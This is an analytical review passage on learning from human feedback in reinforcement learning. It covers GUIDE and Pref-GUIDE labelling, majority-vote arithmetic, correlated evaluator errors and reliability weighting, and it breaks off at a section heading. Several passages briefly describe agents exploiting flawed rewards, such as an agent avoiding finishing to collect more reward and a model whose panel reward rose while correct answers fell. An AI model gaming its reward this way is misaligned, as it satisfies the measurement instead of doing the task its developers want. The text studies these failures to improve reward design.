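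An evaluator who gives feedback by the same rule can look competent with one algorithm and hopeless with another. In a small grid world, MacGlashan and colleagues gave artificial feedback to COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, running each combination 99 times. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved in 100 episodes. When every action had a fixed rating, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning did badly with these fixed ratings because each correct step earned +1, so the agent could collect more reward by not finishing.

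They also produced a failure with TAMER on a physical robot. One of the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. For example, if TAMER predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 would be lower than predicted and would reduce the prediction for staying. The robot would move once that prediction fell below 3. With COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action.

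Under COACH, however, the policy stops changing when the ratings stop, so GUIDE would have nothing to replace the person in its automated phase. Storing old ratings solves only part of the problem. Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to deep neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. Their method reuses stored ratings and weights each one by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the rating counts a fifth as much. But praise given for the long way when the agent still kept turning back continues to push the agent towards the long way.

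A model that predicted advantages would need an input identifying the policy that each rating referred to. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this point to any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence, describing such a signal as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. The regression model in GUIDE has no such input, because Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed mapping from state and action to rating. If an evaluator rates aimless exploring at 0.6 in the first five minutes and, equally often, at −0.2 in the last five, the least-squares prediction is 0.2, so the model keeps rewarding behaviour that the evaluator has come to dislike.

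### How Pref-GUIDE Individual makes its labels

Pref-GUIDE Individual leaves GUIDE's human phase as it is and changes only the reward model that takes over afterwards. It takes the evaluator's first ten ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every trajectory in this window with every other. Ten trajectories give $\binom{10}{2} = 45$ pairs. If trajectories A and B have ratings $f_A$ and $f_B$, the preference label is

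$$y = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } |f_A - f_B| < \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if } f_A > f_B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ji and Chen set $\delta$ to 5% of the feedback range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The window then moves forward by one rating, and the comparisons repeat until the window reaches the end of the recording. Finally, the method fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to all of that evaluator's labels. With 50 evaluators, this gives 50 reward models.

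Suppose three trajectories in a window have ratings of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.20. The first two tie, and both beat the third. If the evaluator had become stricter by half a point, the ratings would be 0.12, 0.08 and −0.30, and the labels would be exactly the same. In symbols, if a rating is the trajectory's merit $h$ plus the current leniency $b$, then

$$f_A - f_B = h_A - h_B + (b_A - b_B),$$

and within five seconds the last bracket is nearly zero. An evaluator whose standard rises steadily by 0.5 over ten minutes moves by less than 0.004 between the first and last rating of a window. Between minute one and minute nine, the same drift amounts to 0.4, four times the tie threshold.

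Even a sudden change in the evaluator's standard does little damage if it happens rarely, because only 45 distinct pairs have one rating from before the change and one from after it.

The labels don't record the size of each difference, since 0.20 against 0.62 and 0.20 against 0.35 both count as a full preference. Ties restore some of this information. With ratings of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.46, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first is preferred to the third. No set of rewards fits all three labels exactly. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit puts the rewards of neighboring trajectories 0.76 apart. Without ties, the model could keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps.

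In the mazes, a cap keeps GUIDE's ratings from outweighing the step penalty. Replacing regression with comparisons also removes this cap, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Unless the developer rescales the rewards, an agent might then get more reward by wandering than by finding the treasure, much like the Q-learning agent that avoided finishing.

### Reused judgements

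Ten minutes at two ratings a second gives 1,200 ratings. A window of ten can start at any of the first 1,191, so the training set has $1{,}191 \times 45 = 53{,}595$ entries. Most of them are repeats, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten ratings. The number of distinct pairs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} (1{,}200 - k) = 10{,}755,$$

where $k$ is the number of places between the two ratings. Each pair therefore appears about five times on average, and all of the labels come from the same 1,200 numbers. Ji and Chen describe this as reusing feedback to create more training data, which is accurate, but the extra entries contain no new judgements by the evaluator.

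The repeats also give more weight to comparisons between ratings that are close together in time. Away from the ends of the recording, two neighbouring ratings share nine windows, while two ratings nine places apart share only one. Just over half of the entries therefore compare moments no more than 1.5 seconds apart, which gives the agent little time to do anything different. A developer could avoid this extra weighting by using each distinct pair once.

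A single careless rating appears in 18 distinct pairs and 90 of the 53,595 entries, which is only about twice the share that one rating has of GUIDE's regression data. But because the entries reuse the same ratings, a developer who treated them as independent evidence would greatly overestimate how much they know about this evaluator's preferences.

### What a short window cannot repair

Subtracting nearby ratings cancels an error they share, but a lapse of attention usually affects one rating more than the other or makes both meaningless. If the evaluator stops moving the mouse, every pair in the window becomes a tie, and the reward model learns that good and bad moves are equally good. An evaluator who always prefers a fast-moving agent will also prefer it within every window, so the labels keep the full bias.

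Random errors are a bigger problem at short range because the trajectories being compared differ less. Suppose each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If one trajectory truly deserves 0.2 more than another, the label is right 64% of the time, tied 22% and reversed 14%. Without the tie range, 24% of the labels would be reversed. If the true difference is 0.8, as it might be between an agent's early and late behaviour, more than 99% of the labels are right.

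Reaction time also matters more at short range. Say the agent makes a brief wrong turn in the fifth trajectory, but a slow evaluator's low rating lands on the sixth. The label for that pair is then reversed. Comparisons with moments several seconds away would still show that something went wrong around then, but the method includes fewer of them.

Comparing ratings only within a short window removes useful evidence as well as drift. Suppose an agent circles near the start in minute two, with every rating close to −0.5, and searches well in minute nine, with every rating close to 0.5. The trajectories within each window tie, so no label shows that the later behaviour was better, even though its ratings were about a full point higher. The reward model can recover this difference only through chains of overlapping windows, or from a few windows that happen to contain both kinds of behaviour.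 Local comparison can't remove a slow change in the evaluator's standards without also removing the evaluator's judgement of slow progress, because both appear in the ratings as a gradual rise or fall.

The method uses 1.5% of the 719,400 pairs that 1,200 ratings could form. In the mazes, an episode lasts up to 15 seconds, so a window covers at most a third of a full-length episode, and the method never compares two complete searches. As Ji and Chen describe the algorithm, a window can also span two episodes. With full-length episodes, nine of every 30 windows mix the end of one search with the start of another, and a higher rating within these windows may reflect the agent's position more than its choices.

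### Ablations and results

Ji and Chen tested the two main components, the moving window and the tie range, by removing one at a time, and performance dropped noticeably in both cases. The drop without the moving window is better evidence than the maps that long-range comparisons do harm, because that test used the same ratings and the same kind of reward model and changed which trajectories the method compared.

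The test covered only the Top 15, the group with the highest cognitive test scores, so it doesn't show whether a five-second window suits everyone. A careful evaluator whose standard drifts needs a short window, but an erratic evaluator with a stable standard might do better with a long one because the true differences are larger compared with the errors. The ablations also don't show whether comparisons are necessary. A regression on each rating minus the average of its neighbours would also remove slow drift, and it would keep the sizes of the differences.

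In the main experiment, the automated phase lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. Pref-GUIDE Individual clearly beat GUIDE in all three games with feedback from the Top 15, but fell slightly below it in Find Treasure with feedback from all 50 evaluators.

Since the 50 include the Top 15, the other 35 must have done worse on average with the new method in that game. For example, if the Top 15 gained an average of 10 points and the whole group lost an average of 1 (invented figures), the other 35 would have lost an average of 5.7. So in Find Treasure the method made results depend more on who gave the feedback, at least between these groups. Ji and Chen blame noise and bias from weaker evaluators, and they next combined the 50 reward models by vote.

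But GUIDE's regression model learned from the same weak evaluators and did slightly better overall, so noise alone doesn't explain the reversal. Regression probably did better because it can still use the broad pattern of an erratic person's ratings, such as higher scores in the minutes when the agent was searching well. Pref-GUIDE Individual relies on rating differences within five seconds, where that person's errors may be larger than the differences caused by the agent's behavior. The gap in Find Treasure was small, though, and could be partly chance.

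## Combining many evaluators by vote

Pref-GUIDE Individual fits each agent's reward model to one person's ratings, so an erratic evaluator affects that agent for the whole automated phase. Ji and Chen's second method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, uses the reward models of all 50 evaluators to compare every pair of trajectories, then trains a new reward model on the average preference. Voting can remove a great deal of error, as long as the reward models do not all make the same mistakes.

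### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two clips 60% of the time. If three such evaluators vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

If 15 independent evaluators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. With 51 evaluators, the majority is right 93% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If all voters are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If that probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, when 15 evaluators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 21% of the time.

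Real evaluators differ in accuracy, so adding more of them can make the majority vote less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes how adding a weaker member lowers the group's average competence but also helps to overrule other members' mistakes. If two evaluators who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert.

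Now take 50 evaluators, of whom 15 are right 75% of the time, 20 are right 60% of the time and 15 are guessing. The expected number of correct votes is

$$15 \times 0.75 + 20 \times 0.6 + 15 \times 0.5 = 30.75.$$

Each evaluator who is right with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of correct votes. The total variance is 11.36, so the standard deviation is 3.37. An even split, with 25 correct votes, is 1.7 standard deviations below the expected number. Under a normal approximation, the vote is therefore right about 96% of the time. The exact figure is 95% if a coin toss settles ties. If only the best 15 evaluators vote, at least eight must be right, which happens 98% of the time.

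| Who votes | How often the vote is right |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 95% |
| The best 15 | 98% |
| The best 35, without the guessers | 98% |
| 15 people picked at random | 82% |
| 15 people picked by an imperfect test | 89% |

The last row assumes that the test picks seven people from the best group, five from the middle and three guessers. A test would do roughly this well if its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with evaluator quality, which is the correlation that the p-value in GUIDE suggests. To beat the vote of all 50, the test would have to find about 12 of the 15 best evaluators. The vote of all 50 makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the vote of the best 15, so an equal vote is most useful to a developer who can't tell who is good.

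The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument for large electorates, which is that when nobody knows who is competent, any stand-in for competence may exclude the wrong people. Research on human annotators also gives some support to selection. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* cites work from several fields in which a smaller, better crowd was more accurate, but notes that it is unclear how many people to keep. In the example above, the number hardly matters once the guessers are removed, since 15 and 35 voters do about equally well.

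Simulated crowds behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) generated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 members, most of whom were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. A vote weighted by estimated reliability made fewer errors than the best single member in nearly every crowd, and an equal vote's error rate was usually at most four percentage points higher than the weighted vote's. But the simulated members made their mistakes independently, with no shared misconception about what good walking looks like.

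### Errors that evaluators share

People who have never met can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and surroundings among the causes. GUIDE's participants rated different agents, but they had the same instructions, view of the maze and software delay setting.

Suppose that on four pairs out of five, each evaluator is right 70% of the time. In the remaining pairs, a fast agent is going in circles while a slow one is searching new ground. Most people find the fast agent more impressive, so each evaluator is right only 35% of the time. Overall, each is right on 63% of pairs. A vote of 50 evaluators is nearly always right on the ordinary pairs and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more evaluators with the same misconception doesn't help. If the evaluators' errors were independent,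 the vote of 50 would be right 97% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters have in common, and $p(S)$ for the probability that one of them is right under those conditions. Given $S$, the voters are independent. As their number grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In the example, the misleading pairs are the ones where $p(S)$ is below one half. They make up 20% of all pairs, so the error rate cannot fall below 20%.

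The correlation between two evaluators' errors in this example is only 0.08, and the same correlation can occur without any floor. Suppose instead that each evaluator is right 56% of the time on four pairs out of five and 91% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is again 63% and the correlation is again 0.08. A vote of 50 is right 84% of the time, but a vote of 1,000 would almost never be wrong. A developer therefore needs to know whether some cases mislead most people, as well as how strongly errors are correlated.

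Correlation does show how quickly extra voters stop adding information. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ voters is $\rho$, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

In both examples, 50 evaluators are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 12.

The most detailed measurements of this effect concern language models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families label the relationship between pairs of sentences, and checked the labels against the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If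 the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, which is closer to an evaluator's job. The panel was right on 92.7% of these items and the best single model on 95.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the single model, because identifying the best model requires correct labels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for online shops, reports a better result from an equally dependent panel. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

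Human evaluators may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate draws labels at random from each item's pool, so it leaves out any tendency of particular people to make mistakes on the same items. It also treats the human majority as correct, so it would count a mistake made by most people as the right answer.

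Training an agent against a panel also pushes it toward whatever the whole panel overrates. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) averaged several reward models for language-model training. The combined models did better than single ones, but the language model could still exploit errors that all of them shared. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that learned to solve maths problems. A panel gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but after extended training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

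### How Pref-GUIDE Voting makes its labels

Ji and Chen begin with the 50 reward models from Pref-GUIDE Individual. They go through the recorded trajectories again in the same five-second windows and form the same pairs, but no longer use the evaluator's own ratings to label them. Instead, each of the 50 models predicts a reward for both trajectories and votes by the rule that earlier turned ratings into labels: 1 for A, 0 for B, or 0.5 if the two rewards differ by less than $\delta$. If $v_j$ is the vote of evaluator $j$'s model, the consensus label is the average,

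$$y = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} v_j.$$

Suppose the agent enters an unexplored corridor in trajectory A and retraces its steps in B. If 34 models prefer A, six prefer B and ten call a tie, the label is $(34 + 5)/50 = 0.78$, with each tie counting as half a vote. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from these labels and supplies rewards during the automated phase. If it were fitted to this pair alone, its reward gap between A and B would be $\ln(0.78/0.22)$, or about 1.27.

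In the original study, each participant watched a different agent. For any recorded pair, 49 of the 50 votes therefore come from models whose evaluators never saw that behaviour. The consensus is partly human judgement and partly extrapolation by neural networks. In Metcalf and colleagues' study with the simulated walker, by contrast, 50 people watched the same two clips. If a situation is missing from nearly everyone's recordings, nearly all the models have to extrapolate, and similar networks may well extrapolate in similar ways.

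The tie margin $\delta$ is also harder to interpret here than for human ratings, where it was 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The voting algorithm applies $\delta$ to the models' outputs, which have no fixed scale, and Ji and Chen do not state whether they rescale the outputs first. If they don't, and $\delta$ is still 0.1, a model's vote is a tie only when its predicted probability of preferring A is between 47.5% and 52.5%. A model that predicts 55% would then cast the same full vote for A as one that predicts nearly 100%.

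A margin on this scale could have the useful side effect of weakening an erratic evaluator's influence. A model trained on contradictory labels tends to predict small reward gaps, so more of its votes would be ties. Those ties would pull the consensus towards 0.5 but would not favour the worse trajectory. If the models' outputs were on a much larger scale, the same margin would produce almost no ties, and the erratic evaluator's votes would count in full. Ji and Chen report no test of the vote without the tie range.

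The consensus label measures the fraction of models that prefer a trajectory, not how much better that trajectory is. If all 50 models slightly prefer A, the label is 1, and training keeps widening the gap between A and B. If 30 strongly prefer A and 20 slightly prefer B, the label is only 0.6.

For the same reason, the choice of voters affects the labels even when the majority verdict stays the same. With the 50 unequal evaluators from the earlier example, the average label in favour of the better trajectory is 0.615, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.47. With only the best 15, the average label is 0.75 and the gap is 1.10. Including the weaker voters rarely reverses the verdict, but it narrows the reward gap.

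### Results for the Top 15 and all 50

In Ji and Chen's experiments, Pref-GUIDE Voting had the best average results in all three games, both for the Top 15's agents and for those of all 50. It did about equally well for the two groups, whereas with the other methods that used human feedback, the Top 15's agents always did better.

Ji and Chen's threshold-proportion figure compares Voting with Pref-GUIDE Individual and GUIDE. They report that Voting had the largest share of evaluators whose agents reached the performance milestones in all games and at all times. All three methods use the same human phase, so any real difference between them must arise in the automated phase. Ji and Chen do not state the shares, so it is hard to judge whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce with 50 people.

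The methods also use different amounts of human feedback. In the mazes, an agent in GUIDE or Pref-GUIDE Individual learns from ten minutes of one person's feedback. With Voting, its labels depend on ten minutes from each of 50 people, or 500 minutes in all. This isn't a problem if a developer wants to train 50 agents or already has the recordings. But a developer who needs one good agent would have to pay 50 people instead of one, and the comparison doesn't show whether voting is the best use of that money.

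In both mazes, agents trained with Voting also did better than those trained with the expert-designed reward. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper bound for GUIDE, and Ji and Chen describe it as an approximate upper bound for hand-written rewards. Human feedback can therefore beat this particular formula, though another might do better.

The comparison also can't establish whether the voted reward caused the difference, because the Voting agents had already spent ten minutes with live human ratings, while the others used the formula throughout. A researcher could test this by taking agents from the end of the human phase and training one copy of each with the formula and another with the voted reward. Both copies would have had the same human ratings, so any lasting difference would come from the later reward.

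### Majority labels and pooled data

Ji and Chen compared their averaged labels with two simpler ways of using all 50 people's feedback. One kept only the majority verdict, so a 26–24 split and a unanimous vote both became a label of 1. The other skipped the vote and trained a single reward model on everyone's data.

Averaged labels did better than majority labels in all three games, which is consistent with how each method treats close votes. A 26–24 split gives an averaged label of 0.52 and a best-fitting reward gap of 0.08, so the reward model learns that the two trajectories are about equally good. A majority label trains it to prefer one of them as firmly as it would after a unanimous vote, although the result would have reversed if two voters had switched. Close votes may be common in the windows, where many trajectories are only half a second apart.

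Pooling won on Bowling but did worse than Voting in Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. The pooled model used the same people's feedback as the vote, so this comparison is fairer than the one with GUIDE. Ji and Chen attribute the maze results to different evaluators giving contradictory labels to similar trajectories, which they say weakened the reward signal.

Conflicting labels alone don't fully explain the difference between pooling and voting, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on contradictory labels also learns an average. If 39 of 50 people prefer A on otherwise identical pairs, both methods lead to a preference probability of 0.78. The methods differ in the step before the averaging. Pooling trains one network to find the common pattern in 50 people's recordings, while voting fits a separate network to each person and then gives each network an equal vote on every pair.

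Fitting a separate network to each person's ratings may explain why the ranking changed between games. Each person gave about 600 ratings in Bowling and 1,200 in the mazes, at two per second. A network trained on 600 ratings may be poor even if the evaluator is good, whereas a pooled network learns from about 30,000. Bowling pictures are also relatively static, so one person's ratings probably apply well to another person's agent. In the mazes, people see different corridors and may prefer different ways of searching, so keeping their judgements separate at first may be more useful. Varying the amount of feedback per person would test this explanation, but Ji and Chen did not do this.

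The ablations used the Top 15's agents, so the results do not show which way of combining feedback works best for agents that start the automated phase after weaker guidance.

Ji and Chen also illustrate the vote with four pairs from Find Treasure. The models favoured an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and in two other pairs they favoured an agent that moved towards a treasure it had found over one that moved away. In the fourth pair, both agents explored equally well and the models had no clear preference. The verdicts are sensible, but most individual evaluators would probably get these pairs right. Harder cases, such as a quick search that misses corridors against a slow, thorough one, would better test the value of voting.

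### How much of the robustness is built in

Ji and Chen conclude that Voting makes an agent's performance less dependent on the quality of individual feedback. For the automated phase, this largely follows from the design, because the same 50 models make the labels for every evaluator's agent, and each evaluator's own model has one vote in 50. The agents still differ in the checkpoint at which they enter the automated phase and in the trajectories that the panel labels.

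In symbols, let the final score of evaluator $i$'s agent be

$$s_i = \mu + c_i + m_i + u_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the effect of the starting checkpoint, $m_i$ the effect of the reward model and $u_i$ luck. Suppose these are independent, with standard deviations of 8, 12 and 10 points. With Pref-GUIDE Individual, the scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{8^2 + 12^2 + 10^2} \approx 17.5.$$

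If Voting gives every agent nearly the same reward model, $m_i$ becomes a constant $m$ and the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{8^2 + 10^2}$, or about 12.8, whether the panel is good or bad. A bad panel lowers all the scores together, which shifts the threshold-proportion curve to the left without widening it.

If a developer used the expert-designed reward formula to train all 50 agents after the human phase, their scores would also move closer together, even though the formula ignores the evaluators. Closer scores alone therefore don't show that a method makes good use of weak evaluators.

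A shared reward model does not guarantee the high average under Voting, however, since the model could have been useless. This one trained better agents than GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual did, which supports the claim that this panel of 50 produced a good reward model. But the experiments include only one such panel, so they cannot show how much the results would change with a different one. The share of evaluators whose agents reach a threshold under Voting is best understood as the share of starting points from which the panel's reward leads to a good agent.

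Ji and Chen do not make clear whether the comparison between the Top 15 and all 50 provides a second panel. They give the number of voting models as 50 in their method section, but later say the reward model performs similarly "whether trained on just the Top 15 or on all 50 evaluators".

If 50 models voted in both conditions, the two groups had labels from the same panel, and their similar results are weak evidence about whose feedback is better. They would show only that the Top 15's better start stopped mattering during the automated phase. If only the Top 15's models voted on the labels for the Top 15's agents, the result is more informative, because two different panels led to similar agents. This is arithmetically plausible, since votes of 15 good evaluators and of 50 mixed ones can both be right well over 90% of the time. A developer could then get the same result with 15 good evaluators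 as with 50 mixed ones, so the comparison helps to decide whether screening is worthwhile only in this second case.

### Who cast the winning votes

Ji and Chen grouped the evaluators by cognitive test score and calculated each group's share of the winning votes to see who influenced the consensus.

| Group | Share of evaluators | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
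| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

Each group's share is close to its size, so low scorers' models agreed with the consensus about as often as high scorers' models. The largest difference is in Hide-and-Seek, where the Top 15's models were on the winning side about 7% more often than the Bottom 15's. In Find Treasure, the difference is 0.3%.

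If the three groups had been right 75%, 60% and 50% of the time, with independent errors, they would have cast about 36%, 39% and 25% of the winning votes. The real groups were much more alike. Ji and Chen take the table as a sign of balanced influence. They argue that adding the lower-scoring groups does not hurt the results because voting dilutes the noise of less consistent evaluators while keeping the useful part of their feedback.

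But if the low scorers' models had been much noisier, they would have been outvoted more often. The table shows little sign of extra noise in those models for the vote to remove. Alternatively, the cognitive tests may predict how well a person guides an agent live but hardly predict what a reward model learns from that person's ratings. In that case, the Top 15's advantage under GUIDE would come mostly from a better starting checkpoint.

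This explanation also has a problem. In Find Treasure, the 35 evaluators outside the Top 15 did worse on average with Pref-GUIDE Individual than with GUIDE, which suggests that their new reward models were weaker. Yet all three groups agreed with the consensus almost equally often in that game. Perhaps most pairs are too similar or too easy to reveal differences between the models, and the weaker models fail on a few important pairs, such as those where the treasure first comes into view. The table counts every pair equally, so such failures would barely affect it.

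Equal shares also don't show whether the consensus is correct. If all 50 models favour a fast-moving agent over a thorough one, every group votes with the majority and the shares match the groups' sizes. The shares would also match if every model guessed at random, and each model would still be on the winning side about 56% of the time, because the winning side is always the larger one. Ji and Chen don't report how often the models agreed overall or how often the consensus matched a reliable judgement of the same pairs, and both figures would be needed to tell these possibilities apart.

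A direct test of robustness would change only the voters. The Top 15's models and the Bottom 15's models could each label the same trajectories, and a researcher could train agents on each set of labels from the same checkpoints. If the Bottom 15's labels produced equally good agents, voting would work with weak evaluators. Dividing the 50 people into ten separate panels of five would show how much results vary from panel to panel, and each panel would supply one point on a threshold-proportion curve.

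Ji (2025) publicly released 31.2 gigabytes of training checkpoints as *Pref-GUIDE Dataset*, with a link to the project's code. If the files include each evaluator's ratings, other researchers could use them to test new panels without recruiting anyone.

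## Estimating each evaluator's reliability and weighting the feedback

Pref-GUIDE Voting gives each of the 50 evaluators' reward models an equal vote, whether the evaluator was careful or guessing. A developer who knew how often each evaluator was right could give the better ones more weight, and could even learn from those who are usually wrong. But developers rarely have correct answers to check the feedback against, so most methods estimate reliability from the feedback itself.

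### Feedback as evidence

Advise, a method that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses feedback from an evaluator of known accuracy. The evaluator says whether an action was right or wrong, and the constant $C$ is the probability that this verdict is correct. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the number of "right" verdicts on action $a$ in state $s$ minus the number of "wrong" ones. If each state has one best action, the feedback gives each action the probability

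$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta(s,a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta(s,j)}.$$

The agent multiplies these probabilities by those of the policy it has learned from the game's reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Advise uses feedback to directly change how likely the agent is to choose each action, whereas GUIDE turns feedback into reward.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several evaluators. Each has their own $C$, and the agent multiplies the resulting probabilities together. Suppose an agent can either enter a corridor or turn back, and three evaluators judge entering the corridor. One with $C = 0.9$ says it is right, one with $C = 0.6$ says it is right, and one with $C = 0.2$ says it is wrong. The odds in favour of the corridor are

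$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 9 \times 1.5 \times 4 = 54 \text{ to } 1.$$

The third evaluator is wrong four times out of five, so their objection is evidence for the corridor, and stronger evidence than the second evaluator's approval. If the developer had assumed $C = 0.8$ for everyone, the odds would have been $4 \times 4 \times \frac14$, or 4 to 1.

This difference can change what the agent does. If the agent would enter the corridor with 10% probability based on its own experience alone, the correct weights raise that probability to 86%, but the assumed ones raise it only to 31%.

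Assuming the wrong value of $C$ does more harm as feedback accumulates. If the evaluator with $C = 0.2$ judges the corridor ten times, about eight verdicts will be wrong, a net six for the worse action. An agent that assumes $C = 0.8$ would treat them as odds of $4^6$, or about 4,100 to 1, for that action. An evaluator who guesses at random can also mislead the agent. Ten random verdicts split at least 7–3 about a third of the time, and the agent would treat such a split as odds of at least 256 to 1.

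### Estimating accuracy during training

Yamagata and colleagues estimate $C$ by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. For a given action in a given state, the first step calculates the probability $P_1$ that the action is the best one, using the feedback, the current estimate of $C$ and the agent's own policy. The second step sets $C$ to the expected share of correct verdicts,

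$$C \leftarrow \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-},$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" verdicts.

Suppose an evaluator has labeled the corridor as right eight times and wrong twice, and the agent's policy gives it a 90% chance of being best. The estimate of $C$ starts at 0.5, where feedback carries no information, so $P_1$ is 0.9. The new estimate is $(0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2)/10 = 0.74$. At 0.74, the feedback strongly supports the corridor, and the next estimate is 0.80, where it settles. If the policy had given the corridor a 10% chance, the same ten labels would have led to an estimate of 0.20.

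The method therefore checks evaluators against what the agent has learned from the game's reward, so a good evaluator can seem to be giving wrong feedback on purpose while the agent is still mistaken. To reduce this risk, Yamagata and colleagues average the reliability estimates over the states the agent visits, giving more weight to states where the agent has learned larger values and the evaluator has given more feedback.

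They tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose values of $C$ ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher had a 20% chance of judging each action. All eight estimates of $C$ converged to the true values, and the agents did better than those trained with a fixed $C$ of 0.8 or with no feedback. When a single teacher gave all the feedback, one with a $C$ of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, as long as the agent estimated $C$. Agents did much worse when $C$ was fixed at the wrong value.

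Eight teachers with evenly spaced accuracies would be right 55% of the time on average. If all eight judged a choice between two actions, an equal vote would be right 62% of the time. A correctly weighted vote would be right 94% of the time, which is better than the best teacher alone.

This approach keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so it needs a limited set of states and actions. In GUIDE's mazes, the states are pictures and the actions are points on a continuous map, so evaluators would hardly ever judge the same action in the same state twice.

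### Accuracy from agreement

Chhan and colleagues estimate reliability without any reward, using only the pattern of who agrees with whom. Every evaluator labels the same pairs, with +1 for clip A and −1 for clip B. If the two clips are equally likely to be the better one, and evaluators $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and make independent errors, the covariance of their labels is

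$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three evaluators who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time have pairwise covariances of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Someone who sees only the labels can work backwards from these to estimate each evaluator's accuracy. For the first evaluator, $(2p_1 - 1)^2 = 0.32 \times 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64$, so $2p_1 - 1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the accuracy $p_1$ is either 90% or 10%. Evaluators who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would produce the same covariances, so choosing between the two solutions requires an outside assumption, usually that most evaluators are better than chance.

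For larger crowds, Chhan and colleagues use a technique called the spectral meta-learner. It puts all the covariances in a matrix and takes the matrix's leading eigenvector $\hat v$, the set of weights that best summarises the shared pattern in the labels. The label for pair $x$ is then

$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i \hat v_i f_i(x)\right),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is evaluator $i$'s label. People who often agree with the others get large weights, and someone who consistently contradicts them gets a negative one.

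The eigenvector can rank evaluators correctly but still give the best one too little weight. In the three-person example, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.93 to 0.60, so any two evaluators can outvote the third. The verdict is therefore the same as in an equal vote, and it is right 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the best evaluator alone.

In simulated crowds, Chhan and colleagues found that the weighted vote made fewer errors than an equal vote about 90% of the time. The advantage was small but tended to be larger when members' accuracy varied more. To test whether it matters for agents, they trained some on labels from two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the weighted vote's error rate was about four points lower, and its labels produced better agents on all three movement tasks. In the other, the two votes were about equally accurate and the agents differed little. Each result averages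 the middle six of ten runs, which excludes the worst failures, the ones that matter most for robustness.

Weights based on agreement would probably change little in Pref-GUIDE Voting. The reward models of high and low scorers on the cognitive tests agreed with the consensus almost equally often, so the groups would get similar weights.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting

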